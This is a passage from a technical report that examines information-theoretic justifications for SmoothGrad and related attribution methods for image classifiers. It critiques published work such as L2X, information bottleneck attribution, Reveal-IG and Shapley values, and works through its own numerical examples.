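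The results on the three tasks fit this explanation. In sound and images, neighbouring values are closely related and the matrix can act as a blur. The gain in accuracy was largest on audio. For text, the matrix has no entries between words, so it cannot blur a ranking of words, and the gains were modest. Gat and colleagues conclude instead that covariance has more effect on continuous data than on discrete data, which the table also fits.

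The covariance matrix could also make the map reflect the class even if the network's derivatives carry no information. Suppose the derivatives are noise, with mean zero, equal variance and no correlation. The products of different derivatives then average to zero, and the expected score of pixel i is proportional to Σᵢᵢ, the variance of that pixel among images of the class. (This is our own derivation, and it omits the division by f.) For the class "zebra", such a network would still produce a map of where zebra images vary. Gat and colleagues did not report the randomisation tests that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed four years earlier. Those tests would show how much this problem affects real maps.

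A plain spatial blur is the most important missing control. It would take four more rankings on the same networks:

1. SmoothGrad-Squared with independent noise, blurred by a Gaussian filter about as wide as the distance over which pixels are correlated.
2. The covariance-weighted score with an artificial matrix, in which covariance depends only on the distance between two pixels.
3. The covariance-weighted score with the matrix of a different class.
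4. Random scores, blurred by the same filter.

If the blurred version of SmoothGrad-Squared did as well as the covariance-weighted score, the class covariance would be unnecessary. If the correct class's matrix clearly beat both the artificial matrix and the wrong class's matrix, the gain would depend on the statistics of the class. The randomisation tests could then show whether the gain also depends on what the network has learned. The random scores would measure how much the test favours smooth maps in general.

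These experiments should be easy to run, since the networks are small and Gat and colleagues have published code with a demonstration notebook. But nobody appears to have run them or published an independent replication of the 2022 results.

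## Mutual information between other pairs of variables

Mutual information relates two random quantities, so calling an attribution map information-theoretic is vague unless the two are specified. The functional entropies of a classifier's labels add up to the mutual information between a noisy copy of one input and its label. Other researchers have used the mutual information between the selected features of a random input and that input's label, between a signal inside the network and a noisy version of that signal, or between an image and its finished attribution map. Most of the resulting methods are alternatives to SmoothGrad and do not explain what it measures.

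### Selected features and the label

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) presents L2X, a method that explains a prediction by selecting a small set of features. The user fixes the size k of the set, such as ten words of a film review, and a neural network called the selector chooses k features from each input. Let X be an input drawn at random from the data, X_S its selected features, and Y a label drawn with the probabilities that the classifier gives for X. L2X trains the selector to maximize the mutual information I(X_S; Y). The randomness comes from drawing different inputs, whereas SmoothGrad adds noise to a single input.

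This mutual information depends on the probability of a label given only the selected features, which an ordinary classifier can't supply because it needs the whole input. L2X therefore trains a second network, the predictor, to estimate that probability. Writing p for the true probability and q for the predictor's estimate,

I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(Y | X_S)]

≥ H(Y) + E[log q(Y | X_S)]

The gap between the two lines is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q, which is never negative. Suppose that both labels are equally common and the selected features always make one label 90% likely. The mutual information is then 0.531 bits, as in the coin example. If the predictor gives that label a probability of 80%, the bound is 0.478 bits. H(Y) does not depend on the selection, so training both networks to increase E[log q] raises the bound.

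Including a feature or leaving it out is a yes-or-no decision, which has no useful gradient for training. L2X instead draws k random sets of soft weights, in which features that the selector scores highly are more likely to get higher weights. It then multiplies each feature by its largest weight across the k sets. After training, it takes the k features with the highest scores.

On film reviews, a classifier given only ten selected words matched its original prediction over 90% of the time. People who read the same ten words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of reviews. On images of the digits 3 and 8, a classifier given only four of 49 patches matched its original prediction 95.8% of the time.

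L2X replaces SmoothGrad. It doesn't use the classifier's input gradient at all, so its bound gives no reason to average gradients over noise.

### The information in one patch

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, measure how much one part of an image adds when the rest is already known. Their method works as follows:

1. Hide a patch of 8 × 8 pixels.
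2. Use a generative network, called PatchSampler, to draw eight plausible replacements based on the surrounding 24 × 24 region.
3. Run the classifier on the completed images and average its probabilities.
4. Compare the average with the probabilities for the original image.

Write p(y | x) for the original probability of label y and p(y | rest) for the average. The pointwise mutual information of the patch with that label is

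log₂ (p(y | x) / p(y | rest))

It is positive if the patch supports the label and negative if the patch counts against the label. The information gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the original probabilities from the averaged ones, which gives one score for all labels together.

Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 0.8 to cat and 0.2 to dog, but 0.5 to each when the patch is hidden. The pointwise mutual information is 0.68 bits for cat and −1.32 bits for dog. Averaging these with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the information gain, 0.28 bits.

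The generative network is needed because crude replacements can distort the classifier's output. For one photograph, a classifier gave the label "ptarmigan" a probability of 0.44. Filling a patch of background with Gaussian samples lowered this to 0.16, while doing the same to the bird lowered it only to 0.19. The background would have looked at least as important as the bird. With PatchSampler, replacing the background made little difference.

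Yi and colleagues compared several methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and pointwise maps had the lowest average area under the deletion curve. Both kinds of map also passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. The main drawback is that a pair of maps could take up to half an hour to compute on one graphics processor.

Information gain is closely related to the functional Fisher scores, a connection derived in this report. Averaged over random images, a patch's information gain is the mutual information between the patch and the label when the rest of the image is known. The functional Fisher terms, summed over labels, bound the same kind of conditional information from above, but with Gaussian noise around one input in place of the distribution of real images. Yi and colleagues therefore estimate this kind of quantity directly and with more realistic samples. Their method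 replaces SmoothGrad, and the connection does not help explain SmoothGrad's mean gradient.

Information gain is small for a pixel that its neighbours predict well, as are the functional Fisher scores for correlated noise. Yi and colleagues therefore score patches instead of single pixels.

### When the selection reveals the label

L2X has a loophole, which two pixels are enough to show. Suppose that each pixel is independently light or dark with equal probability, with values of 1 and −1, and that the classifier reports whether the two match. Either pixel alone carries no information about the label. But a selector that shows the first pixel when they match and the second when they differ lets the predictor work out the label from the position of the visible pixel. The mutual information is then 1 bit, the maximum, although the pixel's value is irrelevant. (This example is constructed here.)

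The loophole exists because L2X trains the predictor together with the selector, so the predictor can learn what each choice of features indicates about the label. A theorem in the same paper describes the best selector using only the probability of the label given the values of the selected features. By that standard, both pixels in the example are worthless. The training objective can therefore favor a selection that is not the best under the theorem.

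Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found this behaviour in practice. On MNIST, L2X selected one pixel per image, and its predictor identified the digit 96.0% of the time. They also proved that the objective itself causes the problem. If the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises each additional feature, then the best solution never needs more than one feature.

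Joint training can also hide a feature that matters for every prediction. If one feature determines which of two groups of features the label depends on, the selector can show the relevant group and leave out the deciding feature, because the choice of group already reveals it. In three artificial datasets of this kind, L2X selected the deciding feature between 24% and 62% of the time.

Their remedy is to train a predictor on random subsets, keeping each feature with probability one half. This predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so it can't learn a code. They used the idea to evaluate existing methods and to build a new one, REAL-X. The table shows accuracy on MNIST in per cent. INVASE is another method that trains its selector and predictor together.

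| Method | Its own predictor | Separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's 11.4% is close to guessing among ten digits. It may slightly understate how well a single pixel predicts the digit, because the evaluator trained on random halves of MNIST images, about 392 pixels each, and would almost never have seen just one pixel. But no single pixel's brightness could plausibly identify the digit 96% of the time. In a separate test on 50 chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods, and REAL-X had by far the best average rank, 1.08.

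A related leak affects SmoothGrad. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call a method class-dependent if its map changes with the class being explained. SmoothGrad is class-dependent because it differentiates the score of one class. A map that explains the true label can give low ranks to features that count against that label, and keeping only the top-ranked features then makes the label look more certain than it is. In one of their examples, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but the chance appears to be 80% if the explanation omits "denies" from the note "denies chest pain".

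A numerical example shows why this counts as a leak. Suppose that the full input gives cat a probability of 0.6 and dog 0.4. If the true label is cat, the map hides the evidence for dog, and the probability of cat rises to 0.9. If the true label is dog, it hides the evidence for cat, and the probability of dog rises to 0.8. The average uncertainty about the label appears to fall from 0.67 nats to 0.15, although the explanation shows less of the input. The additional information comes from the label, which determined what to hide. (The numbers are invented here.)

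A map without access to the true label cannot produce this effect on average. Explaining the predicted label therefore prevents the leak, but the map can still make the prediction look too certain by hiding the evidence against it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath recommend methods designed to preserve the probabilities of all the labels. They compared such methods with class-dependent ones on three medical datasets, scoring each method by the average log-likelihood of the true label as they added features in order of rank. When used to explain the predicted class, SmoothGrad had the lowest score of ten methods on heart recordings (−0.130, against −0.068 for the best) and came seventh of ten on retinal images. On hospital notes, all the methods had similar scores.

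The leak may also have affected Gat and colleagues' masking tests. On images, both the covariance-weighted method and SmoothGrad-Squared did about three points better in accuracy when the maps explained the true label instead of the predicted one.

Class-dependent maps are still useful when the question is about one fixed class. For example, a chemist may want to know only which parts of a molecule make it toxic to bacteria.

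### Noise as a limit on information

Information bottleneck attribution measures how much of an internal signal a network needs for its prediction. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, insert noise at a middle layer of a trained network. If R is a value at that layer, the next layer receives

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as R has across images. When λ = 1, the whole signal passes. When λ = 0, only noise does.

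The information that passes is I(R; Z). The exact distribution of Z is unknown, so they approximate it by the distribution of the noise. The cost of one value is then the divergence between two Gaussian distributions. If R lies u standard deviations from its mean, this is

−log(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²u² − 1]

in nats. For u = 1, the cost is 0 at λ = 0, 0.44 at λ = 0.5 and 2.21 at λ = 0.9. Averaged over images, the cost is an upper bound on the mutual information.

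For each image, the method searches for the values of λ that minimise

cross-entropy of the label + β × total cost

The first term favours a confident prediction of the label, and the second favours noise. A larger β lets less information through. The search takes ten steps with ten noisy copies each, so it needs about as many passes through the network as SmoothGrad with 100 samples. To get the map, the method adds up the information penalties of all the channels at each location and enlarges the result to the image's size.

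Unlike SmoothGrad, the bottleneck method sets the noise separately for each location, and its map shows how much signal remains rather than an average gradient. It is therefore a replacement for SmoothGrad.

The two approaches do agree in one simple case. Suppose that the noise goes directly into the pixels, that pixel i receives a small noise variance sᵢ, and that all pixels have the same variance v across images. The information that remains about pixel i is roughly ½ log(v/sᵢ). To second order, the noisy predictions diverge from the original ones by ½ Σ Fᵢsᵢ, where Fᵢ is the Fisher information of the label for pixel i at the original input. Minimising

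½ Σ Fᵢsᵢ + (β/2) Σ log(v/sᵢ)

gives sᵢ = β/Fᵢ, so the remaining information is ½ log(vFᵢ/β). The pixels then rank in the order of Fᵢ, which is made up of squared gradients. (This derivation is made here. It uses the divergence from the original predictions instead of the cross-entropy of one label.) This is a link to squared gradients at the original input, but not to SmoothGrad's average over larger noise.

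Schulz and colleagues compared their method with SmoothGrad and nine others. The degradation score in the table is the area between two curves, one for removing the most important tiles first and one for removing the least important first. If a hand-drawn box around the object contains n pixels, the box score is the share of the n top-ranked pixels that fall inside it.

| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
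|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.485 | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.572 | 0.620 | 0.593 |

The bottleneck method did best in each column, but it had two advantages on the degradation test: its developers tuned its settings on that test, and it blurs its masks, which tends to improve removal scores. On the box test, a method can score well by finding the object, whether or not the network relies on that object.

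They describe a low score as a guarantee. A location that scores exactly zero contains only noise, so the network did not need it to reach the prediction. However, the network may still use that location when there is no noise. In a picture of two dogs, for example, the method can discard one dog because the other is sufficient.

The fitted masks also leak the label. ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.0% of the original images, but 98.4% with a mask fitted to each image. Schulz and colleagues plausibly explain that the masks remove evidence against the label, but the masks can do so only because the search uses the correct label. When Schulz and colleagues trained a second network to predict the masks without seeing the label, ResNet-50's accuracy with the same β was 66.0%. A map fitted to the correct label can therefore make the network's evidence look much stronger than it is.

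### A bottleneck on the pixels

A middle layer has fewer locations than the image, so the enlarged maps are blurry. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, a 2025 paper from a different group than L2X, put the noise directly on the pixels. Their noisy image is, apart from a change of scale,

zᵢ = √γᵢ xᵢ + εᵢ

where γᵢ is the signal-to-noise ratio of pixel i. A neural network chooses the ratios for one image by minimising the cross-entropy of the label plus β times the average of log γᵢ.

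To convert the ratios into information, they use a theorem that relates mutual information to denoising. The more slowly one's best guess of the pixel improves as the noise shrinks, the more information is still to come. As a formula,

information about pixel i = ½ ∫ eᵢ(γ) dγ, from 0 to γᵢ

where eᵢ(γ) is the mean squared error of the best possible reconstruction. For a pixel whose values have a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, the error is 1/(1 + γ) and the information is ½ log(1 + γᵢ). In practice, a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, estimates the error.

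The method does not quite calculate this integral, because it integrates over log γ starting at log γ = 0, which corresponds to γ = 1 rather than γ = 0. For the Gaussian pixel, this omits the first 0.35 nats. A pixel with γ = 0.5 should have 0.20 nats of information, but the method gives −0.14.

A more serious problem is that the published algorithm trains the denoiser only on the image being explained. A perfect denoiser can memorise that image and return it whatever the noise, so the error is zero and the map is blank. The blank map is correct, because a fixed image has no uncertainty and noise cannot hide or reveal anything about it. Any structure in the map must therefore come from the denoiser's remaining errors. Measuring information about pixels in general would require training the denoiser on many images.

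The average of log γ is also a rough substitute for information. Lowering log γ from 5 to 0 reduces the penalty by the same amount as lowering it from −5 to −10. For the Gaussian pixel, the first change removes 2.16 nats of information and the second only 0.003. (These three checks are made here.)

Chen, Li and colleagues filled an image with noise and restored the original pixel values in the order each method ranked them, until the classifier reached 90% confidence. Averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, their method needed 2.5% of the values, compared with 16.5% for the original bottleneck method, 13.2% for an earlier version that also works on pixels, and 99.5% for Integrated Gradients. The comparison did not include SmoothGrad.

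The test closely resembles the training, which selects pixels that keep the label's probability high when noise covers the others. The test therefore shows that the search worked, but the search may have found a pattern that triggers the label instead of the evidence the network normally uses. Fitting the mask to a wrong label would help distinguish these cases. If about 2.5% of the pixels could also produce 90% confidence in "teapot" for a photograph of a dog, needing so few pixels would not be evidence of a good explanation.

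Like the original bottleneck, this method replaces SmoothGrad.

### From a broad distribution to the input

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) uses noise in a way that does involve SmoothGrad. Its method, Reveal-IG, replaces the path of images in Integrated Gradients with a path of distributions. For photographs, the path starts with independent Gaussian noise around an average image, with a standard deviation of 1 in normalised units. The mean moves towards the input while the standard deviation shrinks to 0.25.

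At each point on the path, let G be the average class score over noisy images with means μᵢ and variances σᵢ². The attribution for feature i adds up two kinds of change:

aᵢ = ∫ (∂G/∂μᵢ) dμᵢ + ∫ (∂G/∂σᵢ²) dσᵢ²

The scores of all features sum to the total change in G between the start and the end of the path.

The first derivative is already familiar. G is the blurred model, so ∂G/∂μᵢ is the SmoothGrad score at that point on the path. The second derivative, ∂G/∂σᵢ², is half the curvature of the blurred model along feature i. Reveal-IG therefore multiplies SmoothGrad scores by the movement of the mean, adds them up, and includes a term for curvature that SmoothGrad misses. (This reading follows from the blurred-model identity and the heat equation; it is derived here.)

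For f(x) = x², G is μ² + σ². At x = 2, the mean contributes 4 and the decrease in variance contributes 0.0625 − 1 = −0.94, for a total of 3.06. At x = 0, SmoothGrad gives 0 and the mean contributes 0, but the total is −0.94 because learning that x is 0 lowers the expected output.

In Reveal-IG, SmoothGrad is thus the rate at which the expected score changes as the centre of the noise moves. In practice, Reveal-IG replaces the SmoothGrad map at a single noise level with a sum over many noise levels and positions, and it does not show that the single-level map is a complete explanation.

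The method's scores measure changes in the class score, not mutual information, despite the paper's title. Shrinking the standard deviation from 1 to 0.25 lowers the entropy of every pixel's distribution by 2 bits, so the amount of information revealed cannot distinguish one pixel from another.

Murphy and Shrestha tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. The first two columns of the table give the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, one with pixels ranked by the size of their scores and the other with only positive scores considered. The last column gives the correlation between the total score of a random set of pixels and the change in the class score when those pixels are removed.

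| Method | By size | Positive scores only | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 | −0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.020 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.080 |

Reveal-IG's largest advantages are on the tests that use the sign of the score, although a correlation of 0.08 is very weak. Those tests put SmoothGrad at a disadvantage, because a slope and a contribution can have different signs. For f(x) = 3x at x = −1, the slope is 3, but the input's contribution relative to a reference of 0 is −3. Multiplying SmoothGrad by the difference between the input and the reference would make the comparison fairer. The difference in sign does not explain Reveal-IG's lead over Integrated Gradients, which already measures contributions.

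Results on three tabular datasets were more mixed. Reveal-IG's maps changed relatively little when the input changed slightly, but KernelSHAP, a method based on Shapley values, did better on the test of signs for all three datasets.

The user doesn't have to choose one noise level with this method, but must choose a path. Paths with the same endpoints can give different scores. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, moving both means together from 0 to 1 gives each feature a score of 0.5. Moving x₁ first gives the entire score to x₂, because x₁ has no effect while x₂ is still 0. Murphy and Shrestha also note that independent noise ignores the correlations between pixels, and that an explanation takes about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.17 for Integrated Gradients.

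### The input and the finished map

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025), in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, apply mutual information to the attribution map itself. They define explanation certainty as Pr(x | z), the probability of the input image x given the map z, the model and the label. A map has high certainty if it leaves little doubt about which image it came from. They then argue that

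Pr(x | z) ≥ exp(I(x; z) − H(x)) = exp(−H(x | z))

so that raising the mutual information between images and maps also raises a lower bound on certainty.

The derivation assumes that pixels are independent and identically distributed, which ignores the arrangement of pixels that distinguishes a dog from a cat.

The step to the lower bound is also wrong. It relies on the plain sum (or integral) of log p(x | z) over all pairs being at least as large as the probability-weighted sum. For discrete values, the opposite is true, because every logarithm is zero or negative and a weight below 1 brings it closer to zero. For example, if a black-or-white pixel's map value matches it 90% of the time, the plain sum over the four pairs is −4.82 and the weighted sum is −0.33.

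A weaker version of the bound survives. By Jensen's inequality, the average certainty over images is at least exp(−H(x | z)) if the values are discrete. In the example, the average is 0.82 and the bound is 0.72. But the bound can fail for an individual image, since certainty is only 0.1 whenever the map value and the pixel differ. (These checks are made here.)

Even a correct bound would not make certainty a good measure of an explanation. A "map" that copies the image does not involve the classifier at all, yet it identifies the image perfectly, so its certainty is 1. By the data processing inequality, no map computed from the image can have higher mutual information with it.

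Luo and colleagues use mutual information to argue that gradients should be averaged over samples from the distribution of natural images, because Gaussian noise produces images unlike those the network learned from. The concern is reasonable, but mutual information is a reason against their proposal. Samples from the distribution of all natural images don't depend on the image being explained, so every image with the same label gets the same map. Given the label, the mutual information between image and map is therefore zero.

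Their proof misses this because it assumes that an averaged map cannot contain more information about the image than a single sample's map does on average. Averaging can increase the information by cancelling noise. If each sample gives a Gaussian signal of variance 1 plus independent noise of variance 1, one sample carries 0.35 nats about the signal and the average of two carries 0.55. (Both objections are worked out here.)

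The proposed method does keep the samples close to the input. It sets each pixel to zero with a probability of about 0.7, computes the gradient, and averages its absolute values over many samples. The paper presents these samples as approximately natural images because a network's internal representations of them lie close to those of ordinary images in a two-dimensional projection. This is weak evidence, since a projection can hide many differences.

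The same paper reports that SmoothGrad maps for a ResNet-50 looked worse after the network was fine-tuned on images with added noise and altered brightness. It concludes that the network had learned to ignore the noise, so noisy samples no longer reveal which features matter. But fine-tuning also changes the network, so the new maps may describe the new network correctly, and judging them by eye cannot show whether they do.

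For their main test, Luo and colleagues measured mutual information between images and maps on 100 ImageNet photographs. Pixel dropping scored higher than SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the raw gradient on every network they tried. However, they had designed the method to increase mutual information, and had also used that measure to choose how many pixels to drop. A map that copied the image would have scored highest on the same test. They propose a replacement for SmoothGrad's noise, but their derivation does not establish their criticism of that noise.

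## What an information-theoretic account has to establish

Functional entropy, feature selection and information bottlenecks all attach an amount of information to a classifier. To turn that amount into feature scores, and to defend the scores as importance, an account has to do five things:

1. Name the two random variables that share the information, and the distribution they come from.
2. Justify how it divides a total among the features.
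3. Show that the scores depend on the trained model.
4. Derive the noise distribution, or declare it part of the question.
5. Predict something that one can check without using the scores themselves.

### Two hard cases

Two small classifiers are enough to test these requirements. Each takes two features, z₁ and z₂, and predicts one of two labels. The input to explain is (0, 0), and its noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature. For simplicity, the data follow the same distribution.

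In the matching-signs case, the label depends on whether z₁z₂ is positive, and the two features are independent. As with the matching light and dark pixels, neither feature alone carries any information about the label, but together they carry one bit.

In the near-copy case, the label depends only on the sign of z₁, but z₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with z₁.

A perfectly sharp classifier has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient methods would return zero at almost every input. The examples therefore use steep but smooth outputs, p = 1/(1 + exp(−100z₁z₂)) in the first case and p = 1/(1 + exp(−100z₁)) in the second. The smoothing lowers the total information slightly, to 0.93 and 0.98 bits respectively.

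With matching signs, the derivative with respect to z₁ is 100z₂p(1 − p). Reversing the signs of both features leaves p unchanged but reverses this derivative, so SmoothGrad is 0. The squares do not cancel. For a fixed z₂, [p(1 − p)]² is a narrow bump around z₁ = 0 with an area of 1/(600|z₂|), and the Gaussian density there is 0.399. SmoothGrad-Squared is therefore about

100² × 0.399 × E[z₂² / (600|z₂|)] = 6.65 × E|z₂| = 5.3

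because E|z₂| is 0.798. The functional Fisher score for one label divides the squared derivative by p. This triples the area of the bump, and the score becomes 15.9. In the near-copy case the factor |z₂| drops out, which gives 6.6 and 19.9 for z₁. The derivative for z₂ is always zero, so its scores are zero too, with or without covariance weighting.

The last two rows of the table measure information directly. Single-feature mutual information is I(Zᵢ; Y), where the classifier's probabilities generate the label Y. Conditional removal replaces a feature with values that are plausible given the other feature, and the score is the information lost:

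I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = I(Z₁, Z₂; Y) − I(Z₂; Y)

| Score | Matching signs, z₁ | Matching signs, z₂ | Near-copy, z₁ | Near-copy, z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Functional Fisher score | 15.9 | 15.9 | 19.9 | 0 |
| Single-feature mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Conditional removal (bits) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0 |

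(All values were calculated for this report.) Someone debugging these classifiers would probably want equal, non-zero scores in the first case and credit for z₁ alone in the second. SmoothGrad-Squared and the functional Fisher score both produce these scores. They rank the features identically, so the result supports squaring but gives no reason to prefer entropy to variance. SmoothGrad fails in the first case only because the input lies exactly where the slopes cancel. At (1, 1), it gives each feature about 0.17.

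Single-feature information does not detect the interaction, and it assigns a positive score to a feature that the classifier never uses. Conditional removal ranks the features correctly in both cases, but its score for the one feature that determines the label in the near-copy case is only 0.13 bits, and would be 0 if the copy were exact.

### The variables and their distribution

A claim about "the information in a pixel" is incomplete unless it specifies a second variable and a distribution. In the near-copy case, the correct values depend on the noise distribution even when the classifier and the variables stay the same. If the noise in the two features is independent instead of correlated, the single-feature information of z₂ drops from 0.85 bits to 0, and the conditional score of z₁ rises from 0.13 to 0.98.

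The source of the label also matters. If Y were the correct label from a dataset instead of the classifier's output, I(Zᵢ; Y) would describe the data and stay the same whatever the classifier had learned.

### Dividing the total

The information scores in the table do not add up to the total. In the matching-signs case, the single-feature scores sum to 0 and the conditional scores to 1.86 bits, while the total is 0.93 bits. In the near-copy case, the corresponding sums are 1.83 and 0.13 bits, and the total is 0.98 bits.

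Shapley values make the attributions add up to the correct total by averaging what each feature adds when it comes first and when it comes last. Each feature gets 0.46 bits when the signs match. In the near-copy case, the used feature gets 0.55 bits and the unused feature still gets 0.43. The correct total does not justify this division, because a different weighting of the two orders would produce the same total.

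Methods that follow a path from a reference to the input have the same freedom. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) points out that the reference fixes the total to be explained, while changing the path between fixed endpoints only moves credit between features. Murphy and Shrestha illustrated this with functions of two features. Once the sum of the two scores is fixed, only their difference can vary, so they mapped that difference for several methods. In one experiment, they moved a small bump in the function around a circle, always far from the input. The Integrated Gradients scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the reference to the input. Reveal-IG showed the same effect more weakly.

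Gat and colleagues treat each feature's functional Fisher term as that feature's contribution, but when the noise is independent, the term is a bound on an average entropy, not a share of the total.

Another option is to report more than one number per feature. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, split a feature's importance into a standalone contribution, a part due to interactions and a part due to dependence between features, and prove that this decomposition is unique. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) separates unique, redundant and synergistic contributions, and identifies which other variables are involved. Both papers deal with importance across a whole dataset. For single predictions, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compares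 a feature's effect on its own with its effect in context. For example, it labels a feature amplified when the context strengthens its effect.

The two hard cases show why this helps. With matching signs, all 0.93 bits come from the combination of features. In the near-copy case, 0.85 of the 0.98 bits are available from either feature, and the other 0.13 only from z₁. A single score per feature cannot convey both facts.

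### Dependence on the trained model

A measure of information can be well defined and still not depend on the classifier. For example, a copy of the input has perfect explanation certainty for every network. The randomisation tests can expose this failure in practice, but a theory should also identify which differences between models change the scores.

Two classifiers for the near-copy data, one using only z₁ and the other only z₂, agree on about 95% of inputs. SmoothGrad attributes each classifier's output entirely to the feature it uses. Single-feature information is 0.98 bits for the used feature and 0.85 bits for the unused one, so it barely distinguishes them. The gap disappears as the correlation between z₁ and z₂ approaches 1.

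Requiring sensitivity to the model limits what else an explanation can achieve. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly related in this way, no ranking of global importance can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete in the sense of ranking every feature. Suppose that one training run produces the classifier that uses z₁ and another the classifier that uses z₂. A faithful ranking must put z₁ first for one and z₂ first for the other, but a stable ranking cannot change. To be both faithful and stable, the ranking must declare a tie, which makes it incomplete. Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in the proof language Lean, and found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging Shapley-based scores over at least 25 retrained models. This is sensible for studying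 the data, but the average no longer explains the particular model that was deployed.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have long disputed whether a feature like z₂ in the near-copy case deserves credit under Shapley values. Calculating a Shapley value requires the model's expected output when only some of the features are known. Observational methods fill in the missing features with values that are plausible given the known ones, while interventional methods draw them without regard to the known ones.

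For a linear model with output z₁, the input (1, 1), means of zero and a correlation of 0.99, the interventional values are 1 and 0. The observational calculation depends on the order:

- If z₁ comes first, the expected output rises from 0 to 1, and z₂ then adds nothing.
- If z₂ comes first, the expected output rises from 0 to 0.99, and z₁ then adds 0.01.

Averaging the two orders gives 0.505 for z₁ and 0.495 for z₂, so an unused feature gets nearly half of the credit.

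*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the objections to both approaches. Critics of the observational approach object that it can give credit to a feature the model ignores, which violates the Dummy axiom. Critics of the interventional approach object that it evaluates the model on impossible inputs. If two standardized features have a correlation of 0.99, the difference between them at the input (1, −1) is about 14 standard deviations from its mean, but independent draws often produce similar inputs.

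The second objection matters little for a classifier that ignores z₂, but it can be serious for others. Suppose, as an example constructed for this report, that the output is z₁ + 5(z₁ − z₂)². The extra term averages 0.1 on the data but 10 on independent draws, so an interventional explanation mostly describes behaviour that no user will ever see. SmoothGrad with independent noise carries the same risk.

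Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application, and support this with three experiments:

- **Mortality:** They trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years, and left out body mass index. The interventional value of body mass index was zero. Its observational value was not, because it correlates with features in the model, such as waist circumference. They suggest that this could help to reveal a model's hidden reliance on a sensitive feature, though simple correlations could also do so.
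- **Loans:** They ranked each applicant's features, then set them to their average values in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.
- **Genes:** They used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. For a sparse linear model, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

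The loan experiment was almost certain to favor interventional values. For a linear score, a feature's interventional value is exactly the change that results from setting the feature to its average, so the experiment tested the method against its own definition. The result is still useful to an applicant who wants to know how changing a feature would affect their score, provided that they can change it without changing the others.

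The gene experiment supports the data side better, because the simulated response provides an independent answer to check against. But Chen and colleagues also found that interventional values did about as well when the model spread its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of the explanation method.

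They conclude that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI, and that the conflict disappears when the features are independent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. For explaining one trained classifier, being true to the model is better supported, since a feature that never affects the output cannot be a reason for it. This argument does not determine which inputs to test the classifier on, or answer the objection about impossible inputs.

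SmoothGrad, its two variants and the functional Fisher score all give zero to a feature the model ignores, so they reflect the model rather than the data. The covariance-weighted version is meant to reflect both, by using noise with the data's correlations while still giving zero to unused features.

### The noise distribution

An account can meet the fourth requirement in two ways. It can derive one noise distribution from assumptions that a user has reason to accept, which neither the log-Sobolev inequality nor the smoothing axioms do. Or it can treat the noise as part of the user's question.

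Measurement error is a good example, because the sensors determine the noise and the ranking of inputs has a definite use, such as deciding which sensor to replace. Suppose a model computes 3x₁ − x₂ from two sensors with independent errors, whose standard deviations are 0.1 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The errors contribute 0.09 and 1 to the variance of the output, so the second sensor matters more despite its smaller weight. These contributions are the SmoothGrad-Squared scores, 9 and 1, multiplied by the variances of the errors, 0.01 and 1.

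For photographs, nobody has identified a comparable question that calls for independent noise at 15% of the pixel range. Yet a neighbourhood must be chosen, because Han and colleagues proved that no simple explanation of a complex model works well in every neighbourhood. They find an input where the simple explanation fails badly, then construct a neighbourhood that contains it. Murphy and Shrestha also acknowledge that different families of noise encode different notions of locality and relevance.

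Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. Reporting the noise makes a map reproducible, but the map is informative only if the noise corresponds to changes that somebody cares about.

### A prediction that could fail

In the matching-signs case, the log-Sobolev bound gives the right ranking, but its value is too high to be a testable prediction, as it was with the steep one-feature classifier. The bound allows the label and one feature to share up to 15.9 nats (23 bits) of information when the other feature is known, but a label with two possible values can carry at most 1 bit.

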